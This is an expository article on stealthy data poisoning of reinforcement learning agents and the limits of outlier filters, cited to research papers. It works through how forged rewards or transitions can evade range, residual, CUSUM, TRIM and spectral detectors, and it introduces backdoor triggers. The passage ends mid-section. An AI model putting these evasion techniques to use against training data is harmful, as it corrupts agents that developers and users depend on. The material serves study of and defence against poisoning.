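# Stealthy data poisoning in reinforcement learning and the limits of outlier filters

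## What data does a reinforcement learning agent learn from, and how is it screened?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent learns from a record of its own experience or that of other agents. Anyone who can change this record can change what the agent learns, which is called data poisoning. A common defence is an outlier filter, which scores data by how implausible it is and removes or flags the data with the highest scores. Some attacks change what the agent learns while keeping these scores low.

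### The record of experience

A reinforcement learning agent might be a robot that carries parcels from warehouse shelves to a packing table. Its state at any moment consists of its position, speed and battery charge, and whether it is holding a parcel. The robot picks an action, such as driving forward or turning left, which leads to a next state and a reward. The reward is a number that the robot's designers use to express what they want, such as 10 for delivering a parcel, −5 for hitting a shelf and 0 otherwise. Often the robot cannot access the state directly and works from an observation, such as a camera image of part of an aisle. It picks actions according to its policy, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s.

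One recorded step, (s, a, r, s′), is a transition: state, action, reward, next state. The sequence of transitions from one run of the robot is a trajectory. Adding up the rewards of a run, with later rewards counting for less, gives the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), defines the agent's task as finding a policy with the highest expected return.

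Many agents approach that task by estimating Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, holds an estimate for each pair of state and action, and each transition moves one estimate a little way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and η sets how far the Q-value moves toward the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot stands one step from the packing table, where driving forward earns 10 and ends the run. The Q-value of driving forward settles at 10 there, and at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 one step further back. If an error in one transition makes a Q-value wrong, the update for the preceding state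 uses that value in its target. Repeated updates then carry the error, discounted at each step, to the values of earlier states.

Agents differ in how long they keep their transitions. Some learn only from what the current policy has just collected and then discard it. Others add each transition to a replay buffer and sample from it throughout training, so a transition from the first day may still shape the policy weeks later. An agent can also learn from an offline dataset, a fixed collection that some other policy produced, perhaps one that nobody can identify any more. Levine and colleagues point to the appeal of offline datasets in robotics, healthcare and driving, where letting an untrained agent gather its own experience is expensive or dangerous. However, the people who train an agent on such a dataset may never have watched the events it records.

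Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can then try out a plan inside the model before it acts. Poisoned transitions can corrupt the world model even if every recorded reward is correct.

### Who can alter the record, and what they can change

The most obvious attackers are those who supply the data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, list malicious curators, malicious crowdworkers and compromised data sources as possible threats. Attackers can also tamper with data collected after the initial training. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, describe a developer who trains a world model on a large general dataset, then periodically adapts it using trajectories from deployed robots.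 The attacker can alter this smaller set of data through a compromised logging path, through the service that gathers the logs, or as an insider with permission to write to them.

A third route opens when many agents contribute experience. If a warehouse firm pools the trajectories of fifty robots, control of one robot is enough to submit false ones. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, describe a medical counterpart, in which an attacker who controls a few devices submits fake sensor readings to a model that guides the treatment of many patients. (Where contributors send model updates in place of raw transitions, the defender can also combine the updates so as to limit each party's influence, a technique called robust aggregation.)

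The attacker's route determines which data they can change. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, separate attacks on states, actions and rewards. In their example of a recommender system, a fake click alters the reward, a false age for a teenage user alters the state, and a fake recommendation inserted into the agent's list alters the action. In the warehouse, an attacker might record a collision as a delivery or add a small mark to the camera image. Hu and colleagues let their attacker change only the next state in each transition, not the state, action or reward. This can still mislead an agent that plans with a world model, because the model learns to predict the next state.

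In a stored trajectory, the next state of one transition is also the starting state of the following one. An attacker who changes only one of the two copies leaves a mismatch that a simple comparison would find. But many training pipelines treat the data as a set of separate transitions and don't make this comparison.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the learning algorithm and the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker has to infer them, for example by training an imitation of the agent on the same experience. Researchers often assume full knowledge to measure the worst case, so their results are a poor guide to how easily an outsider could carry out the same attack. An attacker with access to an offline dataset before training starts can study all of it and pick the most damaging places to interfere. Sun and colleagues point out that someone attacking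 an agent while it learns cannot see all the data in advance, because the agent has not generated it yet.

An attacker may want to lower the agent's return, teach it a particular policy, or plant a backdoor. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the observation contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, if the trigger were a painted mark, a robot with a backdoor would deliver parcels normally until the mark came into view.

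Papers usually limit the attacker by a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker alters or adds. The rate depends on what the poisoned data is compared with. Jagielski and colleagues use both the ratio of poisoned to clean points and the poisoned share of the whole. Adding 25 poisoned points to 100 clean ones gives 25% by the first measure and 20% by the second. The rate also depends on whether the total is a small adaptation set or everything the agent has seen. Hu and colleagues let their attacker alter 10% of 5,000 transitions in their main experiments, after the model has trained on a million clean ones.

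### What each filter computes

A range check is the simplest filter. The defender sets a lower and an upper limit for each recorded quantity and discards any transition that breaks one. In the warehouse, a reward passes if −5 ≤ r ≤ 10, and a position passes if it lies inside the building. This works only if harmful values are extreme. Attack research commonly restricts the attacker to valid values. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, let poisoned points take any value within the range of the training data. Such an attack passes a range check by construction, but it may be conspicuous in other ways, because a point can have a valid value in every column and still lie far from all genuine points. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) found this with poison optimised purely for damage in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*.

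A residual check compares the record with a prediction. The defender trains a reference model of the environment on trusted data, asks it for the next state, and measures how far the recorded next state lies from the answer:

e(s, a, s′) = ‖ s′ − P(s, a) ‖

P(s, a) is the prediction and the bars denote straight-line distance. The filter flags a transition whose residual e exceeds a threshold, and the same subtraction works for rewards. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will reach the 4.0-metre mark, but the log falsely records 4.2 metres, giving a residual of 0.2 metres. If wheel slip makes the model wrong by up to 0.3 metres in normal operation, a threshold below 0.3 would discard good data, so the defender sets it higher and the false position passes. The check therefore works only if the reference model is accurate and harmful transitions deviate by more than the model's normal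 error. Hu and colleagues apply the check in latent space, where each state is the list of numbers that the agent's network encodes it into, so distances there do not correspond directly to metres.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, looks for small deviations that persist. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, the defender first takes the median residual m from clean trajectories and then runs along a new trajectory with a running total:

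Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − κ)

xₜ is the residual at step t, and κ is a slack that Hu and colleagues set in proportion to the typical spread of clean residuals. CUSUM raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. With a median of 0.30, a slack of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.50, a trajectory whose residual is 0.40 at every step adds 0.05 to S each time and reaches the threshold at the tenth step. A single-step check with a limit of 0.60 would have passed every transition. A trajectory with a constant residual of 0.34 never raises S above zero. CUSUM therefore detects only deviations that are larger than the slack and last long enough to accumulate before clean steps pull the total back down. Hu and colleagues choose the threshold on separate clean trajectories, aiming for false alarms on 5% of them.

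TRIM does without a trusted reference model. Jagielski and colleagues designed it for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between inputs and a numerical output. Suppose a dataset of N points contains n clean ones. The procedure fits a model to a random subset of n points, measures the residual of every point in the dataset against that model, keeps the n points with the lowest residuals, refits on those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. In symbols, it looks for the model θ and the subset I that together give the smallest loss:

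min over θ and I of L(D_I, θ), with |I| = n

The outlier filter assumes that most points are clean and that the defender knows how many are. The second assumption is harder to meet. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that underestimating the poisoned share leaves poisoned points in the data, while overestimating it discards clean points and possibly structure the model needed.

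Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the best solution to the problem above. With 20 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, and no penalty term in the regression, that solution has an average squared error at most 1.25 times that of a model trained on clean data alone, measured on a subset of at least 80 of the 100 clean points. The algorithm may stop at a worse solution. They accept that some poisoned points will survive, arguing that points close to the legitimate ones contribute little to the poisoning. This is reasonable when the harm is average prediction error, but the harm to an agent is a lower return, which the bound does not cover. Hu and colleagues adapt TRIM to transitions by ranking them on their residual against a reference model and training on the lowest-ranked share, so a trustworthy model is again needed.

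Two other filters look inside the trained network, and both come from work on backdoors in classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into labelled classes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the idea that a network will amplify a trigger, because the trigger predicts the attacker's label so well. Poisoned images that look ordinary as pixels may then stand apart in the network's internal representation. The defender trains on the suspect data, takes the representation R(x) of each example with a given label, subtracts the average R̄, and finds the direction v along which the representations vary most. Each example gets the score

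τ(x) = ( (R(x) − R̄) · v )²

The defender estimates the largest number of examples that could plausibly be poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains from scratch.

Tran and colleagues show that the method reliably separates clean from poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the examples with a given label and σ² bounds the variance within each group in any direction. This guarantee weakens as poisoned examples become rarer, because it requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned and about 24σ apart when 1% are. The filter can still succeed when the averages are closer than this.

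Activation clustering relies on the same intuition. Chen and colleagues train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each example. For each label, they compress the activations to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres. K-means returns two clusters whether or not any poison is present, so they need a second test to tell whether either cluster is poisoned. One test compares the clusters' sizes, because clean data tends to split into roughly equal halves, while poison tends to form a smaller cluster. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other. A third trains a new network without the suspect cluster and checks which label it gives to the removed examples.

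This method assumes that the poisoned data forms its own cluster and makes up less than half of its class. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean data separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel. In reinforcement learning, transitions also have no class labels, so a defender would have to group them in some other way, perhaps by the action taken. It is unclear from the original method whether poison would stand out within such groups.

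### Sparse, delayed and mixed attacks

A sparse attack alters very few transitions, usually ones the attacker has chosen for their influence. A delayed attack starts after a period of valid data, or causes harm some time after the altered transitions occur. In a mixed attack, the malicious transitions appear among valid ones and resemble them.

A single attack can fit all of these descriptions. An insider at the warehouse might leave the logs alone for six months and then alter forty transitions in a buffer of a million, each by less than the reference model's ordinary error. With so few altered transitions, CUSUM has little to add up, and the guarantee behind spectral signatures is weaker. A residual threshold misses them because the changes are so small. The six-month wait helps the attacker if the defender has relaxed the checks in the meantime, or has come to trust the source and trains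 the reference model on its data.

### Four meanings of "stealthy"

Papers on poisoning use the word "stealthy" for at least four properties, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In the backdoor literature, "stealthy" mostly means that the poisoned model performs normally on its task. Tran and colleagues call their poisoning hidden because the network behaves differently only when the trigger is present and matches a clean network's accuracy on ordinary test images. Testing the finished model on ordinary inputs therefore does not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned examples may still be detectable in the training data, as they were for Tran and colleagues.

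Other papers use "stealthy" to mean that the changes are small. Sun and colleagues limit the total alteration within one round of training and call this limit attack power. Hu and colleagues average the residual over the whole dataset, relative to the size of the prediction, and compare it with the same average for clean data. This average can hide large changes to a few transitions. If the attacker alters a tenth of the transitions and doubles the relative residual of each, the average rises by only about a tenth, assuming the residuals were similar to begin with. A filter that scores transitions one at a time could still find the altered ones.

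Limiting how many changes an attacker makes does not ensure that the changes are hard to spot. Three rewards of one million each would be obvious in a log where the maximum reward is 10. Sun and colleagues call the limit the attack budget and count the rounds of training in which the attacker intervenes, so a small budget can still include many altered transitions. Hu and colleagues count the altered transitions themselves.

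Of the four properties, only passing a named detector is evidence about filters. Researchers test this by running the detector on clean and poisoned data and reporting how often it flags each. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned items flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items flagged. A detector that flags 10% of the poisoned trajectories and 10% of the clean ones does no better than chance. Many papers summarize the trade-off between these rates across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

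Even then, the result applies only to that detector at those settings. It also depends on whether the attacker knew the detection method and tuned the poison against it (an adaptive attacker), and whether the defender could adapt to the attack. Hu and colleagues' attack aims to keep the reference model's error on altered transitions near its normal level, while they describe the defences they test as non-adaptive. They accept that a stronger detector might do better.

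## Why can transitions that look normal one by one teach the wrong policy?

A policy depends on averages over many transitions, but range checks and residual checks score transitions one at a time. An attacker can therefore keep every transition plausible and change only how often each outcome appears in the data.

### Twenty changed rewards

For example, a task might have one state and two actions, Safe and Risky. Safe always gives a reward of 0.5. Risky gives 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Risky averages only 0.2, so the agent should choose Safe. The agent learns from an offline dataset of 1,000 transitions, 950 with Safe and 50 with Risky. Ten of the Risky transitions had a reward of 1.

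The attacker changes 20 of Risky's zeros to ones, which affects 2% of the dataset but 40% of the Risky transitions. Risky now has 30 ones in 50 attempts, an average of 0.6, so an agent that compares averages will choose it. Each time it does, it gets an average reward of 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it could have had.

Every forged transition has the same state, action, reward and next state as a genuine one. It passes a range check because its reward, 1, is valid. A residual check can't tell the two apart either, even with a perfect reference model. The model predicts Risky's average reward, 0.2, so a reward of 1 has a residual of 0.8 whether it is genuine or forged. A threshold above 0.8 keeps all 30 transitions with a reward of 1, and a threshold just below 0.8 discards them all, including the ten genuine ones. In this task, discarding them would lead the agent to choose Safe, which happens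 to be right. But if Risky gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.2, its average reward would be 2, four times that of Safe, and a filter that deleted its rare successes would hide this advantage from the agent.

TRIM, the trimming procedure of Jagielski and colleagues, makes the estimate worse in this example. Suppose the defender correctly tells it to drop 20 points. The first fit puts Risky's average at about 0.6, so each 1 lies about 0.4 from the prediction and each 0 lies about 0.6 from it. TRIM drops the 20 remaining 0s, all of them genuine. The next fit puts Risky at 1 with no error, and the procedure stops. The variant that Hu and colleagues use avoids this because it ranks transitions against a model trained on clean data. That model predicts 0.2, so the 1s have the larger residuals and the filter drops 20 of the 30 1s. It can't tell forged 1s from genuine 1s, but it leaves Risky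 with ten 1s in 30 attempts, an average of 0.33, and the agent chooses Safe.

The attack relies on Risky's randomness. Safe always gives a reward of 0.5, so any other value would stand out. Random next states can also hide an attack. If an action can lead to either of two states, an attacker can swap the recorded outcomes. In an environment without randomness, the attacker has to keep any changes within the reference model's error.

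The damage can also reach states whose transitions the attacker never touched. Suppose an earlier state lets the agent go left, to the choice between Safe and Risky, or right, to a room that always gives a reward of 0.55. Going right is better, because the choice on the left is worth only 0.5. The poisoning makes the left appear to be worth 0.6, so the agent goes left, takes Risky and gets 0.2 on average.

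### One dataset, two possible worlds

A defender who has only these 1,000 transitions can explain them in two ways. In world A, Risky gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, and an attacker changed 20 rewards. In world B, Risky gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and nobody changed anything. Thirty ones in 50 attempts is exactly the expected number in world B.

Any method that works from the data alone, whether a filter, a training algorithm or the two combined, behaves the same way in both worlds because it receives the same input. An agent that ends up choosing Risky loses 0.3 per decision in world A, and one that ends up choosing Safe loses 0.1 per decision in world B. If the agent chooses at random, the mixture with the best worst case takes Risky a quarter of the time, and it still loses 0.075 per decision on average in either world. Similarly, a filter that removes 20 ones in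 world A also removes 20 ones in world B, where all of them are genuine.

This example uses exact counts, but counts in real samples vary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by coupling, which means generating both worlds' data from the same random draws and counting where they differ. In the example, an attacker in world A could change each of Risky's zeros to a one with probability 1/2. Risky's recorded rewards would then follow world B's distribution exactly, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The number of changes would vary around 20, so an attacker limited to 20 changes could do this a little more than half the time.

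The defender can choose better by knowing how much of the data an attacker could have changed. If at most 20 rewards are false, Risky's genuine record contains between 10 and 50 rewards of 1, and its average reward lies between 0.2 and 1. A cautious defender can rank the actions by their lowest possible average, choose Safe, and accept the loss of 0.1 in world B. If the defender knows that nobody had access to the data, Risky is the right choice.

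Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage of the states and actions, no method can compensate for not knowing what share of the data is corrupted. If an algorithm's loss on clean data shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, then for every corrupted share up to one half there is a task on which it loses at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/4. In their construction, a rare action's share of the data equals the corrupted share, so the attacker can forge every record of that action. With a share of 2%, 20 of 1,000 transitions would be Risky, and the dataset would list a reward of 1 for each when the true reward was 0. An algorithm that does well on clean data has to choose Risky here, since the data could be clean.

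### What a trusted reference adds

World B drops out once the defender has a trustworthy estimate of Risky's average. Suppose the defender ran many earlier trials and found it to be 0.2. In 50 attempts the defender then expects 10 ones, with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8

The dataset contains 30 ones, about 7 standard deviations more than expected. The chance of getting at least that many is below one in a billion. The test cannot identify which transitions are forged, but it shows that the Risky transitions as a group are wrong. The defender can reject the dataset, or ignore its Risky transitions and use the trusted average.

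The residual check failed with the same reference value of 0.2 because it tests whether each individual 1 is plausible, while the new test checks the proportion of 1s.

The defender still has to pick the right group to test. Suppose Safe gave a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average stayed at 0.5. The total reward over all 1,000 transitions would then have a standard deviation of about 15.7, and 20 extra rewards of 1 would raise it by only 1.3 standard deviations. A test on the whole dataset would miss an attack that is easy to detect by testing Risky alone. CUSUM also adds up evidence, but along a trajectory, where the 20 forged rewards may be far apart.

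The reference must also be accurate. If the defender had made only ten trusted attempts at Risky, two of which were rewarded, the estimate of 0.2 would be uncertain. With that uncertainty included, the recorded average of 0.6 would be just under 3 standard deviations above the trusted average.

An attacker who knows about the test can forge fewer rewards. If the alarm goes off at 3 standard deviations, the attacker can add eight ones to the expected ten without triggering it. This lifts Risky's average to 0.36, which is not enough to beat Safe. The attack works only if Risky is already nearly as good as Safe. If Risky gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.45, four forged ones, an excess of only 1.1 standard deviations, would typically lift its average above 0.5. The agent would then lose an average of 0.05 per decision. In this example, the group test limits the harm from poisoning but doesn't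 prevent it. Such small losses can add up over many decisions. A defender who tests thousands of groups will also get some false alarms.

### A lower bound for corrupted offline data

With two actions, the agent estimates only two averages. In a larger task, it estimates one for every state-action pair, and an attacker can concentrate all the corrupted transitions on a single pair. Zhang and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any offline method.

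They consider tasks with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, where the average reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The clean dataset has N transitions, whose states and actions come from a fixed distribution ν. The attacker inspects the data and replaces up to εN transitions with arbitrary ones. A learner L turns the result into a policy. Their bound is

min over L and ν of max over M and f of SubOpt = Ω(dHε)

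SubOpt is the difference in expected total reward between the best policy and the learned one. M is the task, f is the attack, and Ω means "at least a constant times". d measures the size of the task. For a plain table of states and actions, d equals S × A, the number of state-action pairs, so the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to that number, the length of a run and the corrupted share of the dataset.

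The minimum over L covers every method that uses only the dataset, including any filter followed by any training algorithm. The minimum over ν means that the bound holds even if the learner chose, before knowing the task, how often each pair would appear in the data. The bound also holds when the attacker can change only rewards and must plan the changes from ν without seeing the dataset.

The proof is the two-world argument on a larger scale. Suppose a task has 50 states and 4 actions, which makes 200 state-action pairs, and the dataset has 100,000 transitions. At least one pair must have at most 500 transitions. An attacker who can alter 0.2% of the dataset can change 200 transitions. If all 200 belong to that pair, the attacker alters at least 40% of its transitions, as in the Safe and Risky example.

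Zhang and colleagues then construct two tasks that differ only in their rewards:

- In the first task, one pair pays 1 with probability SAε/2, which is 0.2 with these numbers. No other pair pays anything.
- In the second task, that pair pays as before, but the rarest pair pays 1 with probability SAε, which is 0.4.

In the second task, the rarest pair has about 500 × 0.4 = 200 ones in the clean data. The attacker has just enough changes to turn them all into zeros, which makes the dataset look as if it came from the first task. A learner then loses 0.2 per step in the second task if it chooses the ordinary pair, or in the first task if it chooses the rarest pair.

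The factor H comes from the layout of the tasks. The states form a tree, and the rewards lie at the ends of its branches, where the agent can repeat the same action for the rest of the run. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of states so that the agent can reach these ends in roughly half the run or less. One wrong choice then lowers the agent's reward at every remaining step.

The attacker's budget is enough only if the rarest pair appears, and yields a reward, no more often than expected. Zhang and colleagues give each condition a probability of at least one half, so the two datasets coincide at least a quarter of the time. Their theorem is stated more strongly: no algorithm can do better than the bound on all tasks with probability above 1/4. Sun (2022), one of the co-authors, gives a tabular version in *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, with a loss of SAε/2 and a probability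 of 1/2. It requires ε ≤ 2/SA, which keeps the reward probability SAε/2 from exceeding 1. The argument from the coinciding datasets supports the claim that algorithms fail in a fixed share of cases, which is enough to show that the loss grows with SA.

For the Safe and Risky task, SAε/2 is 2 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.02, far below the actual loss of 0.3. The bound assumes the data most favourable to the learner, spread evenly over the state-action pairs, but Risky made up only 5% of that dataset. An attacker who poisons rarely visited pairs can therefore cause a much larger loss than the bound.

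The error here grows with the number of pairs. In simpler problems, as Zhang and colleagues point out, robust methods can estimate an average, or fit a model to labelled examples, with an error that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. An agent has to estimate a separate average for each pair from data that mixes them all together. Once the number of pairs reaches 1/ε, an attacker can control all the data about one of them. With 1,000 pairs, corrupting 0.1% of the dataset is enough. Collecting more data doesn't help if the corrupted share stays the same, but it does help if the attacker can alter only a fixed number of transitions.

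Better algorithms cannot remove this dependence, but they can come close to the bound. Zhang and colleagues give a method whose loss on evenly spread data matches the bound up to factors of H. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose loss has a corruption term that matches the known lower bound for linear tasks. The algorithm needs to know the total amount of corruption, and the data must cover what a good policy would do. Such guarantees limit the harm without identifying the forged transitions.

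An agent that can still experiment is harder to mislead. If it tried Risky 500 times in 1,000 attempts, 20 forged attempts would raise Risky's average only from 0.20 to 0.24. The best lower bound that Zhang and colleagues cite for such online learning is of order Hε, with no factor for the number of pairs, but they say no known algorithm reached it without additional information.

### Which tasks can an attacker poison cheaply?

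The lower bound concerns the worst task of a given size, so a defender can't use it to judge whether a particular task is easy to poison. For plain tables, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), that an attacker who can rewrite the rewards freely can make any chosen policy the best one in tasks where every policy keeps returning to every state. In the Safe and Risky task, the attacker could make Risky the better choice by lowering Safe's average reward from 0.5 to just under 0.35 and raising Risky's from 0.2 to just over 0.35. Rakhsha and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it changes the rewards as little as possible.

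A table makes this easy because each pair has its own reward, which the attacker can change without affecting any other. Most large tasks have too many pairs for a table, so the agent generalises from one pair to similar ones. A false reward for one action then changes the agent's estimates for others, which can make the attack harder.

The linear MDP is a simple model of such generalisation. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. In a linear MDP, a feature map φ assigns each pair a list of d numbers, and both the rewards and the probabilities are weighted sums of these numbers:

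r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) P_h⁽ⁱ⁾(s′)

Here h is the step within the run, θ_h is a list of d reward weights, and each P_h⁽ⁱ⁾ is a fixed probability distribution over next states. The Q-values of the best policy are weighted sums of the same features. A plain table is the special case where each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA in the lower bound.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) separates the linear MDPs that an attacker can poison with a small total change to the rewards from those that an attacker cannot. The total is the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy π†. It knows the task, watches the agent learn over T runs, and can change each reward before the agent receives it.

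They call a task attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow π† in all but a vanishing share of the runs, with total tampering that grows more slowly than T. This must work against every no-regret learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. The average tampering per run then also tends to zero, so the attacker does most of it early on.

To test a task, one looks for false reward weights θ† that make the margin g as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

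Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + g for every other action a

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h

‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

Q† denotes Q-values under the false rewards, and the first two conditions apply at every step in every state the target policy visits. The first condition makes the target action better than every alternative by at least g. The second keeps the target action's own reward unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards once the agent follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false weights. The task is attackable for that target policy if and only if the largest possible g is above zero. For a finite task, finding this g is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

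The second condition can stop an attacker, as in the case of a delivery robot whose true reward is 0.5 per kilogram of parts or tools. The robot can carry 1 kg of parts, 1 kg of tools, or a mixed load with 0.4 kg of each, so the mixed load earns 0.4 and the other two earn 0.5. An attacker who wants the robot to choose the mixed load must leave its reward at 0.4, so the false rates for parts and tools must add up to 1. At least one rate is then 0.5 or more, and a single-item load always looks better than the mixed one. The largest g is −0.1, so the task is not attackable for this target. The attacker could make both rates negative so that the mixed load appeared to lose the least, but would then have to falsify that load's reward on every trip. The attacker could more easily teach the robot to carry only parts, because cutting the tools rate to zero leaves parts ahead by 0.3.

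The proof that a positive margin suffices follows the same reasoning. The attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone and substitutes the false reward for all other actions. Each departure from the target policy then appears to lose the agent at least g. A no-regret learner therefore departs from the policy in a share of runs that shrinks toward zero, and the attacker changes rewards only in those runs.

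For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that resists attack, and they use a variant of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs. If an attack succeeded with little corruption, this learner would follow the target policy almost all the time and receive almost entirely genuine rewards for it, so its estimates for the target actions would be close to the truth. Because it would still prefer those actions, its estimates would provide false weights with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative g. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also treat a margin of exactly zero as not attackable, but their briefer argument for this case covers only attacks of the form in their optimisation problem.

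This result is compatible with the lower bound for offline data because the two limit the attacker differently. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter a fixed share of the data, such as 2%, however much data there is. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask whether an attack can succeed when the amount of tampering per run shrinks toward zero. An attacker who can alter 2% of the rewards indefinitely may still succeed on a task that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues class as robust. Their classification also concerns one target policy at a time, and an attacker who only wants a lower return has many policies to choose from. It doesn't cover whether a filter would detect the false rewards.

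Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their condition on four standard tasks. FrozenLake, a small grid world, is a table and therefore already linear, but the other three tasks are not. A neural network first learned a linear description of each task. Because its training is random, the same task yielded some descriptions that were attackable under the condition and others that were robust. The researchers collected 100 of each kind and attacked agents for up to 20,000 runs. The target policy was to run backwards in Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to climb the wrong hill in MountainCar, and to hold the pendulum sideways rather than upright in Pendulum. In FrozenLake, an attack counted as successful if the agent failed to reach its goal.

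Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested each prediction by checking whether the attacker's total cost levelled off and whether the agent showed the target behaviour. The table gives the share of cases in which the outcome matched their prediction.

| Task | Attackable: cost levels off | Attackable: agent shows target behaviour | Robust: cost does not level off | Robust: agent does not show target behaviour |
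|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were more reliable for attackable cases than for robust ones. The agent showed the target behaviour in 7% to 12% of the cases predicted to be robust. The FrozenLake figures are weaker evidence than the others, because an agent that has learned badly will also miss the goal.

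Half-Cheetah appears in both classes, so "robust" here describes what the network learned about the task, not the task itself. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee may hold for the original environment. They also used artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions to test how errors affect the classification. When the margin was clearly positive or negative, noise in the reward weights almost never changed the result. When the margin was within 0.1 of zero, agreement fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Even small errors in the features often reversed the classification, which is a serious limitation in practice because the network has to learn the features.

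An attacker who doesn't know the task faces a similar difficulty. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a two-stage attack for this case, which first steers the agent while collecting data and then computes the false rewards from estimates. Under a long list of conditions, the total tampering it needs grows no faster than about T^(3/4), which is slower than T. If the attacker's calculation finds no workable false rewards, the task may still be vulnerable to a different attack or to the same one with better estimates.

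## How few altered transitions are enough?

An attacker needs enough false transitions to outweigh the genuine ones that affect the same decision. In the Safe and Risky example, 20 changes were enough because only 50 of the 1,000 transitions involved Risky. The attacker needs even fewer when targeting a rarer state-action pair or a decision that determines most of the return.

### Pairs with few samples

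Suppose the dataset still has 1,000 transitions but only 10 of them are Risky, two with a reward of 1 and eight with a reward of 0. Changing four of the zeros to ones raises Risky's average reward from 0.2 to 0.6, above Safe's 0.5. The attacker has now altered 0.4% of the dataset instead of 2%, though still 40% of the Risky transitions.

The smaller sample also makes the attack harder to detect. Thirty ones in 50 attempts would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. The chance of six or more ones in ten attempts is much higher:

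Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0064, summed over k = 6 to 10

A defender who tests only this pair would have good reason to be suspicious. But if the defender runs the same test on 10,000 pairs like this one, about 64 will raise an alarm by chance, and the forged pair will be hard to pick out among them.

The defender could require eight ones before raising an alarm. This cuts the expected number of false alarms to about 0.8, but the attacker's six ones then go undetected. The defender could instead ignore the Risky records of all 65 flagged pairs. This stops the attack and discards only about 640 genuine transitions out of 100,000. But if Risky had really improved since the defender measured its trusted average, this rule would discard the evidence of that improvement.

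The 64 false alarms are also pairs where chance alone makes Risky look better than Safe. An agent that lowers estimates based on few samples is less likely to mistakenly prefer Risky because of either chance or altered transitions.

### States where one action decides the return

A single wrong action also does more harm in some states than in others. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Standing still for one step does almost no harm while the ball is far away, because later moves can make up for it, but it loses the ball when the ball is about to pass the paddle. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor attack that exploits this difference and reports that it worked with 0.003% of the training steps poisoned.

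The attacker wants the agent to take a target action a† whenever the trigger is present. Cui and colleagues define the attack value of a state as the return lost by doing so:

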